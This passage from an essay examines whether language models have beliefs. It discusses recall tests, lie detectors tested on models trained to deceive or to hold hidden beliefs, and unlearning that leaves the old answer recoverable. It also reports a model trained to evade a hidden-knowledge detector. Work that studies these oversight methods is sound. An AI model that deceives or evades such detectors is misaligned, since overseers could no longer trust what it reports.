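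However, a model can pass the encoding test by completing a passage it has memorized, so the 95–98% figure is not a count of beliefs. The Burundi model could pass the test this way too. Recall after reasoning is better evidence of belief, because the model has to answer without being given the original passage.

Recognizing an answer is often easier than producing it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, each in ten wordings. The models could judge whether an answer was correct before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. The models also had to reject wrong answers, which matters because a model can say "yes" to a pair of names just because they often appeared together.

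### A lie needs a belief to contradict

A speaker lies by asserting something they believe to be false, so a lie detector needs a way to establish what a model believes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This definition uses the correct answer as a proxy for belief. If someone told the Burundi model to deceive and it answered "Tanzania", the reply would count as a lie even though the model had no belief to contradict. Conversely, a model that gives a wrong answer about a fact it has encoded may only have failed to recall it.

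In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning and on further tasks. Four detectors had worked better on more capable models when 31 other models lied on instruction. On the 13 trained models, the three of these that used hidden states or output probabilities did much worse. The fourth, which read the written reasoning, still achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (0.5 is chance), partly because Cooney had selected models whose reasoning showed their beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

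Role-play makes the problem harder, because a model may write from the point of view of someone with different beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight probes, many of which failed, especially at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers by the same character. They call for training data that separates truth from other properties that usually accompany it, which the probes that failed on negation also needed.

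It may also be unclear whose belief a detector should find. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's inferred beliefs change while it reasons, so the model may hold a belief in one conversation that it would not hold in another.

### Removing the sentence but not the fact

Developers sometimes try to make a model unlearn dangerous information. Stopping the model from producing a particular phrase may be enough if it has stored only that phrase, but if it has stored a factual association, other questions may still elicit the information.

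Davidson and colleagues tested this by changing the answer in every training sentence about a fact and continuing to train the models. The models soon gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked whether each answer was correct, they confirmed both. The new sentences included no statement that the old answer was wrong. The old answer may have survived only as an association between words, and the experiment replaced facts instead of using a dedicated unlearning method. Even so, a user might recover the old answer by suggesting candidates one by one, and a developer who checked only the answers the models generated would have missed it.

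Sutradhar and Roger note that researchers have also used false documents for unlearning, replacing dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. The gravity example suggests that this method is less reliable when the original knowledge is well established, because the model could still identify the falsehood when asked to look for it.

Reading hidden states may help find such remnants. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding knowledge that a model won't reveal, including in models that have undergone unlearning. The researchers managed to train a model to evade it, and they recommend using it alongside other checks.

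### People are inconsistent too

The objection to all these tests is that people would fail some of them. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, considers people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but tend to act as if they thought otherwise. Schwitzgebel calls this an in-between case, in which it isn't quite right either to attribute the belief or to deny it. Other philosophers reject this account of belief (e.g. Moore and Botterill, 2023, *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*), but few would dispute that people are inconsistent. If people still count as believers, it seems unfair to deny beliefs to a model because it fails a reverse question.

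This is a good argument against requiring perfect consistency, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept it. They require only enough coherence for the idea of belief to be useful. But the objection gives little reason to credit the Burundi model with a belief. The model can only complete the sentence, while the people in Schwitzgebel's example can explain what they claim to believe, draw conclusions from it and argue with someone who denies it, even if some of their behavior conflicts with it.

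Smolin and Wilder's method offers a way to measure the difference. A model may call an event 60% likely and still refuse a favorable bet on it, as people sometimes do. If one underlying number predicts most of the model's answers, it may have a belief that it expresses inconsistently. If not, there is less reason to say it has a belief. Applying the same analysis to people's answers would show how much consistency we normally expect of a believer.
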